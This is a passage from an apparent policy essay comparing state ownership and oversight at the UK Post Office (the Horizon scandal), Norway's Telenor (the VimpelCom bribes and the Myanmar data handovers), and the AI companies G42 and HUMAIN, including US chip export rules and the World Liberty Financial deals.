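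Neville-Rolfe moved to another post that July, and UKGI did not tell the next minister, Margot James, that the review existed. If an official had followed up the letter, they might have discovered Swift's report and the decision to stop the work he recommended. The Department thinks finding them could have settled the dispute without a long court case.

In 2014 and 2016 it was too late for the government to prevent most of the convictions, many of which dated from the 2000s, but it could have cleared people's names and compensated them sooner. The Department estimates that a proper response to Second Sight might have shortened the scandal by about five years. A much earlier warning did not reach even the company's managing director. In 2004 the company settled a postmaster's claim after an expert concluded that Horizon was defective and had probably caused her shortfalls, but the managing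 director never heard about the report.

### What the company was protecting

The Post Office's managers had a brand to protect even though the company had no private investors. In April 2015 its communications director, Mark Davies, proposed ways to take the dispute "from the spotlight". The inquiry also heard about the death of Martin Griffiths, a postmaster who took his own life in 2013 after the company wrongly accused him of stealing £100,000. According to the NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*, witnesses said the company paid his widow compensation in instalments, had her sign a non-disclosure agreement and arranged for a media lawyer.

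Money probably mattered too, though it is harder to say how much. The government decided how much to subsidise the loss-making parts of the business, and the company was under pressure to need less subsidy. Each shortfall that a postmaster repaid was one less loss to explain to its shareholder. Admitting that Horizon was unreliable would have meant repaying that money and facing claims from everyone the company had wrongly prosecuted. Government oversight may have added to this pressure, since James told the inquiry that UKGI's link to the Treasury increased the risk that UKGI would focus on financial goals.

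All these motives were at work when a group of postmasters, eventually 555, sued the Post Office in 2016. The Department describes the company's strategy as "deplorably cynical", because one of its aims was to make the case so expensive that the postmasters would have to give up or settle. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* puts the whole scandal's legal costs to taxpayers in the hundreds of millions of pounds. The postmasters had to find outside funding to challenge a company that the government owned. Secure public ownership probably made a long legal fight easier for the Post Office to afford, but it did not cause the company's defensiveness, since private companies also fight expensive cases.

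### The 2019 judgments

In March 2019 the High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, found that the postmasters' contract carried an implied duty of good faith. The Post Office's board responded by considering an application to remove him from the case for bias. This time the information reached senior people in the government, which owned the Post Office. Kelly Tolhurst (the junior minister), Greg Clark (the business secretary) and the Department's most senior official all thought the application was a terrible idea.

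The government objected to the application, but its representative on the board, UKGI's Tom Cooper, joined the discussion and left before the vote. Lawyers had advised that nobody connected with the government should take part in a decision to challenge a judge. The Department thinks he could have put the ministers' view forcefully and voted against the application. The board went ahead, and Tolhurst complained that she was accountable for the company but could not stop the application. The government could have dismissed directors, but it had no power to give the company a binding instruction on a particular decision.

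In his later judgment, which dealt with the software itself, Fraser compared the company's defence of Horizon to maintaining that the earth is flat. In December 2019 the Post Office agreed to pay the claimants £58 million, most of which went on legal fees.

Ministers approved the settlement while still relying on the Post Office's advice that only about 200 postmasters were likely to be affected beyond the 555 who had sued. The public, as the company's owner, is now paying for harm that its representatives failed to prevent. By 30 September 2026, the state had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that Fujitsu had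 accepted a moral obligation to contribute but had not yet paid anything.

### Overseeing software without technical expertise

The Shareholder Executive's expertise was in finance and corporate governance, so it relied on the Post Office for information about Horizon, and the Post Office relied in turn on Fujitsu. A finance specialist can see from a company's accounts whether it is losing money, but will find it much harder to tell from them whether the software behind them is recording transactions correctly.

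The Post Office brought in outside experts but controlled their work. As questions from one firm, Second Sight, became more difficult, the company withheld documents it had provided before, citing data protection and legal privilege, and eventually ended the firm's appointment. Investigators would have been in a stronger position if the government had hired them, guaranteed their access and received their reports directly.

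A government that owned an AI developer would likewise need its own specialists to examine the models and rerun the safety tests. Outside complaints might help less than they did at the Post Office, where postmasters knew they had not taken the money, because people harmed by an AI system may not know it was involved.

Technical expertise would have solved only part of the problem, though. Nobody needed to understand Horizon's code to see that the Clarke advice and the Swift Review were serious. The government needed the right to see such documents and officials willing to ask for them. MPs had neither technical staff nor access to the company's files, but by 2015 some 140 of them were supporting the postmasters. They had heard similar stories from people with no obvious reason to lie, and Neville-Rolfe took this more seriously than her officials did.

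### The inquiry and the changes since 2018

The inquiry's chairman, retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. It covers the harm to postmasters and their compensation. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation* (2025) lists 19 recommendations on these subjects. Williams also found that some senior Post Office employees knew that the original version of Horizon, in use until 2010, could make errors. He left most questions of individual responsibility and governance for later.

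Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, said that the other five volumes would appear together and were "still some months away". He has to warn anyone he intends to criticise and consider their replies. In mid-November the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's website still listed only the first volume. The inquiry may yet disagree with the Department about who was to blame and whether the arm's-length structure was at fault.

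The government has already changed parts of that structure. In 2018 the Department created its own Post Office policy team, which gives ministers a source of advice other than UKGI. Two postmasters now sit on the board. UKGI still appoints the shareholder's representative. The Institute of Directors, a professional body, has suggested replacing that role with more distant supervision. An inquiry into a failed nuclear clean-up contract had found that a similar dual role blurred UKGI's oversight of the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority.

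Since 2020 the company's articles have also given the government a general power to direct it. The Department thinks ministers would very probably have used this power to block the attempt to remove the judge in 2019. It would have been much less useful in 2013 or 2016, when the managers and the chairman were keeping the most important documents from ministers. By the end of 2024, the government had promised legislation to address such withholding by placing a duty of candour on public authorities and officials, with criminal penalties for breaking it.

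## Telenor: state ownership at arm's length

British ministers left the Post Office to its managers and learned too late what the company had done. Norway also leaves its companies to their managers, but under published rules that reformers often cite as a model. Telenor, a mobile operator with customers in the Nordic countries and Asia, is a useful test of how those rules might work for AI companies, because it sells technology abroad and holds sensitive data about millions of people. The Norwegian state owns 53.97 percent of Telenor's shares, and private investors own the rest.

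### The rules of the Norwegian model

The Norwegian government set out its ownership policy in a 2022 white paper, *Greener and more active state ownership*. The Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries holds the Telenor shares, while another ministry and the Norwegian Communications Authority regulate the telecoms market. The officials who benefit from Telenor's dividends therefore do not write the rules for its competitors, although both ministries answer to the same cabinet.

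The state exercises its influence by voting at the general meeting, like any other shareholder. Telenor's shareholders elect two-thirds of a body called the corporate assembly, employees elect the other third, and the assembly elects the board. The government does not put ministers or serving officials on the board, whereas the Post Office's board included an official. Between meetings, ministry officials talk regularly with the company. They can ask questions and give opinions, but the board makes the decisions and is responsible for them.

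The Norwegian Government's *State ownership in numbers* divides the state's companies into two categories. In the first, which includes Telenor, the state wants the highest possible return over time, earned sustainably. In the second, it wants companies to achieve public policy goals, such as health services, as efficiently as possible. The state expects companies in both categories to respect human rights and to carry out due diligence, which means checking whether their business harms anyone.

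These rules follow most of the OECD's advice to state owners, including that they explain why they own each company. The white paper's reasons for state ownership include keeping head offices in Norway and preparing for emergencies. Both benefit Norwegians, and neither gives the state much reason to consider a company's customers in other countries.

*Explaining State Ownership in Listed Companies in Norway* (2023) describes the model as a compromise between trust and distrust, in which Norwegians trusted the state to behave like a passive private owner but not to run industry. The compromise is not entirely stable, as the government promised in its *Introduction and summary* to the white paper to use its ownership more actively to promote public interests such as the climate.

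### What the model has achieved

The state has controlled five of Norway's biggest listed companies since 2001, and together they make up about half the value of the Oslo exchange, according to *Explaining State Ownership in Listed Companies in Norway*. Private investors hold the remaining shares even though the state can often outvote them. They would probably be less willing to do so if they expected ministers to use the companies to reward supporters, as Italy's parties used the state banks.

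At the end of 2021 the Norwegian state owned 70 companies worth NOK 1,179 billion, according to the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries' *New report to the Storting on state ownership* (2022). By the end of 2025 its holdings were worth NOK 1,296 billion, about 10 percent more, not counting the dividends it had collected. The government's annual ownership report, *Statens eierrapport 2025*, puts the return on the listed companies at 10.3 percent in 2025, up from 4.9 percent in 2024. Over the same period, the unlisted commercial companies' return on equity fell from 5.2 percent to 2.3 percent.

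The figures of 10.3 and 2.3 percent are good evidence that a state can own a large part of its country's industry for decades without draining the companies or driving away private shareholders. The gap between them does not show that a stock exchange listing improves a state company, because the first figure includes changes in share prices, while the second compares a year's profit with the capital in the business. The figures also do not show whether private owners would have earned more.

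### Bribes in Uzbekistan

Telenor's first major scandal occurred at VimpelCom, a company it partly owned but did not control. Telenor held about a third of VimpelCom, a mobile operator based in Amsterdam that did most of its business in Russia and other former Soviet countries. In February 2016, VimpelCom admitted paying more than $114 million in bribes between 2006 and 2012 to enter and stay in the Uzbek market. American prosecutors later identified the recipient as Gulnara Karimova, the daughter of Uzbekistan's president at the time. VimpelCom and its Uzbek subsidiary agreed to pay American and Dutch authorities $795 million.

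Through Telenor, the Norwegian state had a claim on roughly 18 percent of VimpelCom's profits (54 percent of a third) but no vote of its own. Telenor nominated some of VimpelCom's directors, which added another layer between citizens and managers. The American and Dutch authorities did not charge Telenor. The accounting firm Deloitte reviewed Telenor's conduct and found no sign that its employees had taken part in the corruption, but it criticised how executives had handled an employee's warning in 2011.

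In October 2015, before the settlement, the trade minister, Monica Mæland, said she no longer had confidence in Telenor's chair, Svein Aaser, and he resigned. Her main complaint was that he had not been open enough with her ministry about the VimpelCom affair. Arm's-length ownership still left her with power over the chair, since few chairs can stay once the majority shareholder wants them gone. But she could act only on what she knew, and by then the first bribes had been paid nine years earlier.

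### Customer data in Myanmar

Telenor won a licence in Myanmar in 2013, after the generals began to share power with civilians, and opened its network there in 2014. Mæland visited that year. A photograph published with Fossen's *Telenor og norske myndigheter hånd i hånd til Myanmar* (2026) shows her in Yangon with two Telenor executives. The business grew to 18 million subscribers.

Myanmar's army seized full power on 1 February 2021 and then ordered Telenor to block websites, help with surveillance and hand over customer data. Telenor's subsidiary repeatedly gave the regime historical traffic data, including call logs, names, addresses and customers' last known locations. Dagens PS's *Telenor-skandalen*, citing the broadcaster NRK, reports that Telenor's own analyses suggested as many as 500 customers might risk arrest if it complied. The News International's *Norway telecom giant under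 fire for alleged role in Myanmar junta crackdown* reports an allegation that Telenor complied with 96 percent of the requests.

Telenor was less willing to operate interception equipment, which would have let the regime listen to customers directly. Telenor (2021) said that using it without legal safeguards would breach the company's values, and that this conflict made it impossible to stay in Myanmar. In July 2021 it announced that it would sell the subsidiary to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company. The authorities then said they would approve the sale only with local ownership, which increased the risk that the business would end up with someone close to the army. Telenor completed the sale on 25 March 2022.

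Zhang (2026) explains in *What telecoms leave behind when they exit a country* that a telecoms company making this kind of sale hands its buyer location records, device logs and connections to interception systems, along with the masts and cables. Telenor maintains that it never activated the interception equipment, but police now suspect that it broke sanctions law by including surveillance equipment in the sale. Leaving the country spared Telenor from operating the equipment itself but did not protect customers from the next owner.

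### The complaint to the contact point

The OECD has guidelines for multinational companies, separate from those on state ownership. Each participating government must set up a national contact point, a body that hears complaints and offers mediation but cannot order compensation. In July 2021 SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, complained to the Norwegian contact point on behalf of 474 civil society groups in Myanmar. It argued that Telenor had not properly assessed the danger the sale posed to customers, consulted the people affected or disclosed enough information.

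The two sides met in Stockholm in June 2022 and agreed that every option for selling the business carried severe risks for customers and for the 734 employees in Myanmar. Telenor also agreed to pay for a study of the digital risks facing people there and to explore setting up a fund to help those in danger. The mediation collapsed in 2024, apparently because the two sides could not agree on what the fund should be or how to design it.

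The Norwegian National Contact Point published its findings in December 2025 in *Final Statement SOMO on behalf of 474 CSOs vs. Telenor ASA* (2025). It concluded that Telenor's due diligence had not matched the severity and likelihood of the harm, and that the company was wrong to systematically put its own employees ahead of everyone else at risk. It also thought Telenor would probably have had more ways to protect people if it had planned for a responsible exit before entering the country. The contact point recommended that Telenor help pay for the fund.

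Telenor (2025) replied that an employer cannot give instructions that put its employees' lives at direct risk. It added that planning an exit before entering a market did not formally become part of international standards until 2022 or 2023, and that the contact point had left out confidential information about Telenor's risk assessments.

The first of these replies is hard to dismiss, because an executive in Oslo who ordered staff in Yangon to refuse a demand from the army would have been risking other people's lives. But handing over the data also put lives at risk, and the people it endangered had no more choice than the employees. The contact point's argument about planning is more useful because it applies to a time when the company still had choices. Telenor could have kept less data, arranged to delete it, or decided which staff to move abroad after a coup. Telenor is right that the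 formal standard came later, but generals had ruled the country for decades before the company entered, so it could have foreseen without a standard that they might return to power.

The government was in an awkward position in these proceedings because the state owned most of Telenor and also appointed the contact point judging it. *Tidligere Telenortopp fikk prestisjeverv av UD* (Røst 2026) reports that the foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, appointed Telenor's former human rights director to the contact point while the complaint was pending. SOMO's Joseph Wilde-Ramsing called this absurd. The contact point still found against Telenor, so the appointment does not appear to have protected the company, but it gave the complainants a reason to doubt the process.

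### Police investigations and a class action

On 15 September 2026, police searched Telenor's headquarters near Oslo. *Telenor siktet for mulig medvirkning til forbrytelse mot menneskeheten* (Røst, 2026) describes two investigations. The national criminal police suspect the company of complicity in crimes against humanity because it gave customer data to a regime that was attacking civilians. The security service is investigating the equipment in the sale, for which Telenor had no foreign ministry permission. Telenor is now formally a suspect, which in Norway is a step short of indictment. The company said police were not investigating any individuals.

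A prosecutor told NRK that nobody doubted how difficult Telenor's situation was, but that the law sets limits even in extreme situations. He also thought people at several levels of the parent company, as well as the subsidiary, had probably been involved in handling the requests. If he is right, Telenor cannot attribute the disclosures solely to frightened local staff.

Two days after the search, a district court agreed to hear a class action by customers. Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken* reports that a Swedish organisation, the Justice and Accountability Initiative, filed the suit in April on behalf of at least 1,253 people. The organisation is asking for about €9,000 per person, or at least NOK 130 million in total. One of the complainants is the widow of Phyo Zeya Thaw, a rapper and member of parliament whom the regime executed in 2022. Global Voices' *Norway’s Telenor telecom faces lawsuit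 for giving user data to Myanmar junta* (2026) reports that, according to her, soldiers arrested him right after the regime obtained his account information.

The timing she describes does not by itself prove that Telenor's data led to the arrest, since the regime had informers and other sources. Telenor denies liability. It says local law required it to hand over the data, that its employees risked "imprisonment, torture or the death penalty", and that the regime alone is responsible for what it did to its citizens. In late November 2026 the customers were still pursuing their claims, according to Flamman's *Telenor lämnade Myanmar*.

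State ownership would also weaken any financial penalty. If Telenor paid NOK 130 million in damages, the state would bear about NOK 70 million through its shares. If a court fined the company, the state would collect the whole fine but lose slightly more than half of it as a shareholder. A criminal conviction could still hurt Telenor's reputation and its managers, who may care more about that than about the money.

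### The minister and Parliament

Under the ownership policy, the board and managers were responsible for how Telenor responded to the regime and for the sale. But the policy does not excuse the ministry from following up its own expectations on human rights. To find out what the ministry had done, Parliament's oversight committee asked the trade minister, Cecilie Myrseth, for the records of the government's talks with Telenor. Digi.no's *MDG vil tvinge næringsministeren til å overlevere Telenor-dialog om Myanmar* reports that she refused three times, arguing that releasing them would destroy trust in the state as an owner.

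Her argument has some merit. Managers who expect Parliament to read the minutes will tell the ministry less, and Telenor's private shareholders could object if confidential business information became public. Julie Stuestøl, a Green member of the committee, answered that state companies do not usually give out information that contributes to executions, so an exception here need not affect other state companies. Parliament could also read the documents in confidence, which would address much of the concern about private shareholders.

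The committee opened a formal inquiry in December 2025 and in April 2026 asked the Auditor General to investigate. After the police search, Sylvi Listhaug, the leader of the opposition Progress Party, again demanded the documents. She wanted to know whether the government had given Telenor any advice or recommendations, according to Digi.no's *Listhaug ber regjeringen svare etter Telenor-siktelse*. The government's reluctance to release the documents is hard to reconcile with the VimpelCom affair, in which a minister forced out Telenor's chair for telling her too little. Without them, legislators cannot tell whether the ministry raised the danger to customers with the company, encouraged it to comply or stayed silent.

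### Independence and responsibility

Closer political control might not have protected Telenor's customers. A minister choosing between a Norwegian company's staff and strangers in Myanmar might have made the same decision as the company, and a minister who ordered staff to refuse the army's demands might have caused deaths among them. Private owners would have faced the same demands. Arm's-length ownership changed who had to answer for the decision. The government could take the dividends and join in the opening of the business, then say the board was responsible when the army began using the company's records.

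Arm's-length ownership therefore keeps politicians from using a company for their own ends, but also lets them disown its conduct. Norway could make its ministers more answerable without giving up much of that protection. It could require any state company entering a country with a record of repression to publish a plan for leaving, including what it would do with personal data, and ask the board about the plan every year. The minister would not decide individual cases, but would have to defend in Parliament whether the plan was adequate. A state-owned AI developer with foreign customers would need a similar plan, because it might hold their private conversations with its models as well as their names and locations.

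Even a better policy would depend on politicians who answer to Norwegian voters. On 8 October 2026, Telenor had a major service failure. The next morning, according to NRK's *MDG krever Telenor-redegjørelse. Vurderer kontrollsak* (2026), the Greens demanded that Myrseth come to Parliament and explain how the government had followed up earlier problems. Parliament's inquiry into Myanmar had begun almost five years after the coup. Part of the difference is that a network failure is obvious at once, while the disclosures about Myanmar took years to emerge, and the Greens pressed the government on both. But a minister who ignores angry customers in Norway can also lose their votes, and Telenor's customers in Myanmar could not vote in Norwegian elections.

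They can still use Norwegian law and European institutions. Digi.no's *Telenor-kunde fra Myanmar klager Norge inn for Esa* (2026) reports that one former customer has filed a complaint against Norway with the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks whether Norway follows the European market rules it has adopted. He argues that the Norwegian authorities failed to protect his personal data when Telenor sold the business.

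## G42 and HUMAIN: AI companies chaired by members of ruling families

Senior members of the ruling families chair the AI companies of Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia, so the governments cannot distance themselves from the companies' decisions as Norway's ministers could by saying that Telenor's board had decided how to respond to the army in Myanmar. The two best known companies are Abu Dhabi's G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN. Both build data centres, rent out computing power and develop Arabic language models.

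### Owners, directors and business

G42's chair is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The Abu Dhabi Media Office's account of the board's last meeting of 2025 names six other directors. Three come from G42 shareholders. Khaldoon Al Mubarak runs Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, Egon Durban is from the American investment firm Silver Lake, and Brad Smith is Microsoft's president. The other three are Jassem Al Zaabi, a senior Abu Dhabi official; Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive; and Martin Edelman, an American lawyer.

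One G42 subsidiary, Core42, provides cloud computing. Another, M42, is a health care company that works with data from the Emirati Genome Program, which had sequenced more than 500,000 genomes by 2024. G42 also developed Jais, an Arabic language model, with the American chip company Cerebras and an Abu Dhabi university. The company is building a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

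Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs MGX, a G42 affiliate that invests in AI. *Sovereign AI, but Who Watches the State?*, an opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, describes MGX as a $100 billion investment vehicle that the UAE created in 2024 with Mubadala and G42 as its anchors.

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched HUMAIN in May 2025. The PIF's press release, *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (OMalia 2025), names Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as HUMAIN's chair. He also chairs the PIF and is prime minister, so he leads the company, its main shareholder and the government that regulates it.

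Saudi Aramco, the national oil company, became HUMAIN's second shareholder in November 2026, a year after signing a non-binding outline of a deal. According to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026), the purchase is complete and leaves the PIF with 51 percent. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets, so the cash alone does not show how the two sides valued HUMAIN.

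The Saudi state controls Aramco too, so the deal did not give HUMAIN an independent owner. Aramco also plans to use HUMAIN's services across its operations, which makes it a customer as well as a shareholder. If HUMAIN charged Aramco $100 million more than a competitor would, HUMAIN's profit would rise by $100 million, and Aramco would have a claim on $49 million of that. This would leave Aramco $51 million worse off and the PIF $51 million better off, partly at the expense of Aramco's private shareholders. If HUMAIN charged too little, Aramco would gain at the PIF's expense. Aramco's outside directors can question such a contract, but the state makes the final decision at both companies.

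### The case for patient capital and speed

Xiao, G42's chief executive, made the case for this kind of company at Davos in January 2026. He said that success in AI infrastructure depends on trust, execution and long-term investment, according to the company's press release (G42, 2026). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, spoke alongside him and stressed the importance of partners who can supply gigawatts of power.

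G42 was advertising itself, but its argument is serious. A large data centre needs land, electricity, permits, money and customers, and in most countries a developer must negotiate for each separately. A company whose chair helps to run the state can settle several of these at once. A sovereign wealth fund can also provide patient capital, meaning money from an investor willing to wait years for a profit. Private shareholders who want quick returns might never pay for a campus on this scale.

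HUMAIN has moved fast. EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026) reports that a contractor has started work on an SAR 8.8 billion (about $2.3 billion) order for a 250-megawatt data centre. HUMAIN is aiming for 1.7 gigawatts of capacity in 2027 and 3 gigawatts by 2030. Demand from abroad is less certain. In October 2026 the cloud company Nebius signed a preliminary agreement with HUMAIN and a partner for up to 50 megawatts, under 2 percent of the 2030 target.

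HUMAIN also wants to depend less on its patient owners. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, told EnterpriseAM that it would sign up customers first and then use their contracts to attract loans and outside shareholders. Lenders could be a useful check, because a bank has to assess whether the customers will pay. But a soft budget constraint would weaken this check, and a bank would also worry less about payment if the customer were Aramco.

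In principle, an owner who can wait for profits could make an AI company safer by holding back a risky model. G42's board has promised to expand the company's safety frameworks as it introduces AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in health care, finance and government services, and to keep the technology in line with national values and security requirements. As national security adviser, the board's chair has a large say in those security requirements.

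### What remains of the OECD standard

The OECD recommends separating owner from regulator and keeping politicians off company boards. G42 and HUMAIN could not meet these recommendations through better procedures alone. Sheikh Tahnoon and the crown prince would have to give up some of their positions. Modern Diplomacy similarly objects that the UAE invests in AI through MGX while an official council shapes the country's AI rules.

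Dismissing the chair would also be difficult. In Norway, a trade minister who had lost confidence in Telenor's chair could make him resign. But the crown prince chairs both HUMAIN and the fund that is its majority shareholder. Abu Dhabi's ruler could presumably replace his brother, Sheikh Tahnoon, as chair of G42, but a minority shareholder such as Microsoft could not.

The parts of the standard that do not require separate people could still apply. Both governments could publish their reasons for owning the companies, have outside auditors check the companies' accounts, and disclose the terms on which ministries and other state companies buy from them. Independent directors could review contracts between HUMAIN and Aramco. These measures would mainly help lenders, private shareholders and foreign customers, who can take their money elsewhere if they dislike what they learn. Emirati and Saudi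 citizens would be better informed but could do little with the information, because they do not elect their governments. The OECD thinks of officials as trustees for the public, but officials whom the public cannot remove are free to ignore it.

Having a security official chair the company is most worrying where the company holds personal data. Myanmar's army had to demand call records from a company it did not run. If the UAE's national security adviser wanted data from G42, he would be asking a company he chairs, and managers who objected would have to refuse their chairman. This weakness is structural and does not show that he has ever made such a request.

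### Microsoft's stake and the break with Chinese suppliers

Americans have more power over G42 than anyone in the UAE outside the ruling family, because G42 needs American chips. They first used this power to press G42 over its ties to China. According to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*, in 2024 G42 got rid of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and sold its stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. These steps were costly and are the clearest change in G42's conduct that outside pressure has produced.

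Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion in the same year. Microsoft's president, Smith, joined the board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed what Microsoft calls an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, the only parties are the companies, which developed it in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. The agreement is binding and covers security, responsible AI, and compliance with American and international trade law. In its announcement, Microsoft did not explain who checks compliance or what happens if G42 breaks the agreement.

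The effect of this agreement is hard to separate from that of the chip controls. The Decoder's *NYT*, a summary of a 2025 *New York Times* investigation, reports that the Biden administration allowed the UAE only a small number of advanced chips, through the partnership with Microsoft, and that G42 agreed to remove certain Chinese technology as part of that arrangement. Most likely, G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers because it wanted the chips, and the agreement turned this into a commitment. Microsoft probably could not have obtained that commitment alone, since other cloud companies would have been happy to sell to G42.

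Smith is better placed than the presidential directors at COMSAT were because he need not rely only on board papers. He can draw on Microsoft's engineers, and G42 runs important systems on Microsoft's machines. But he has only one vote, and he represents Microsoft, not the public. The Abu Dhabi Media Office puts Microsoft's investment at $15.2 billion, ten times the price of its original stake, which gives Microsoft a strong reason to stay on good terms with the chair.

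The commitments the Americans obtained in 2024 protected American interests, mainly by keeping advanced technology away from China. None of the known commitments gives Emiratis a say in what G42 does with their medical records or in how their government uses its AI agents.

### Chips without a licence until April 2027

Under a Trump administration rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, G42 and Core42 can receive advanced AI chips without an export licence until 6 April 2027 (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). If they fail to "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep this status. The Secretary of Commerce would decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The Commerce Department, which issued the rule, also promised to look favourably on licence applications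 involving MGX.

The rule does not define "US company", a phrase that appears only in its introductory explanation. The binding text does not mention nationality, and it ends the two companies' approval on 6 April 2027 unless the department gives notice otherwise. Even if G42 had American owners by then, it would apparently still need that notice to keep its approval.

Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, received the same access with no expiry date. Emirati government agencies did too, but their approval does not cover state-owned corporations. The American government therefore distinguishes between the Emirati state and its companies, even though Sheikh Tahnoon holds senior positions in both.

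Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports critics' fear that Chinese customers could rent G42's computing power. They could do this over the internet while the chips stayed in Abu Dhabi. The rule requires approval for every end user of the chips, and older restrictions on who may use them still apply, but its new provisions do not mention remote customers. An American shareholder would not prevent this either, unless somebody checked who was renting the machines.

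So far the rule has led to more discussion than action at G42. Days after it took effect, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. By September, Bloomberg was reporting exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to CoinGape. In November, G42 told EnterpriseAM only that it already had substantial American ties, kept assessing its options and would comply with all applicable requirements.

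### What becoming an American company could mean

Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition before and did not know how seriously to take it. G42 might only need to incorporate in an American state, which would leave Sheikh Tahnoon in charge, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares. A third possibility is to place the most sensitive parts of the business under a separate, American-controlled board, much as foreign-owned American defence contractors do.

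The Trump administration may have wanted a way out in case American technology reached China, or something to trade in wider negotiations with the UAE. It may also want shares for the government, as it has obtained in other strategic companies. Each aim would lead to a different judgement of what is enough. The administration would care about inspections and customers if it were worried about China, but it might prefer never to settle the question if it wanted a bargaining chip.

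A sale to American owners would damage one of G42's main products. G42 offers governments and industries in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", which means computing power that stays under their legal and political control. American law enforcement officers with a warrant can make an American company hand over data wherever the data is stored. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise the core pitch". He is probably right about the marketing, but G42's independence is already limited. It uses American chips, keeps essential systems on Microsoft's cloud and has promised Microsoft that it will follow American trade law.

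Sheikh Tahnoon also has some bargaining power. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, American forces have bases in the region, and Emirati investors own shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Silver Lake would lose money if G42 lost its chips, and both have influence in Washington. A threat to cut off G42's chip supply in April 2027 is therefore less credible than it was in 2024, when the American government had not yet approved large exports and could keep refusing them.

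It is doubtful that Emirati citizens would gain from a sale. American courts and disclosure rules might expose more of what the company does, and one family could no longer dismiss every director at will. But American shareholders would have no duty to the Emirati public, and more of the profits would leave the country.

### The World Liberty Financial deals

American pressure on G42 also depends on how impartially officials apply it. Companies and funds linked to Sheikh Tahnoon have done two large deals with World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Donald Trump and his sons founded in 2024 with the family of Steve Witkoff, now a presidential envoy.

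In the first, according to Outlook India's *Trump, World Liberty Sued Over $2.5 Billion UAE Crypto Deals*, an investment vehicle that Sheikh Tahnoon backs agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty, shortly before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. In the second, MGX used World Liberty's stablecoin to buy a $2 billion stake in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, here one dollar. The issuer invests the dollars it receives and normally keeps the interest. At 4 percent interest, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year while the tokens stayed in circulation.

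| Date | World Liberty | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Sheikh Tahnoon's vehicle agrees to buy 49 percent | |
| May 2025 | Witkoff's son Zach announces MGX's use of the stablecoin | Two weeks later, the White House approves a plan to supply the UAE with hundreds of thousands of chips, many of them for G42 |
| By January 2026 | | American officials approve advanced chips for G42 |
| July 2026 | | G42 gets access without a licence until April 2027 |

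Few dispute that the deals took place. World Liberty publicly defended the sale of the stake, and Trump reported earning $1.4 billion from his cryptocurrency ventures in 2025. The Decoder reports that Witkoff supported the UAE's request for chips while he still had a financial interest in World Liberty, which the White House said he was selling. Sacks, who was central to the chip negotiations, had an ethics waiver. His investment firm's early backers included another fund that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees, though the White House said Sacks had no financial interest in the chip deal.

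The claim that the money influenced the chip decisions is an inference, based mainly on the order of events. World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, said that Trump and Witkoff had no role in the sale of the stake and had not been involved in the company since Trump took office, according to Geo News' *Trump family cryptocurrency firm World Liberty Financial's 49% stake sold*. The White House denied any link between the investment and the chips. A spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, said that Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that "there are no conflicts of interest".

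Other motives could explain the approvals. The administration was loosening chip exports generally, and in May 2025 it announced the end of a Biden-era rule that restricted them worldwide. The Commerce Department justified the July 2026 rule by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its investments in the United States and its improved export controls. But G42 and Core42 are the only Emirati companies that the rule exempts by name. The Decoder also reports that members of the National Security Council wanted tighter limits, and that Trump dismissed six of the council's staff, including David Feith, whose departure left Sacks with more influence. This is equally consistent with a payment having bought favours and with Trump having always wanted to sell the chips.

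An official has a conflict of interest when they have a personal stake in pleasing someone affected by their decisions, even without proof of a bargain. Three ethics lawyers told the *New York Times* that the deals broke long-standing American norms. Trump's children manage the trust, but he would still know that money from Sheikh Tahnoon was benefiting his family.

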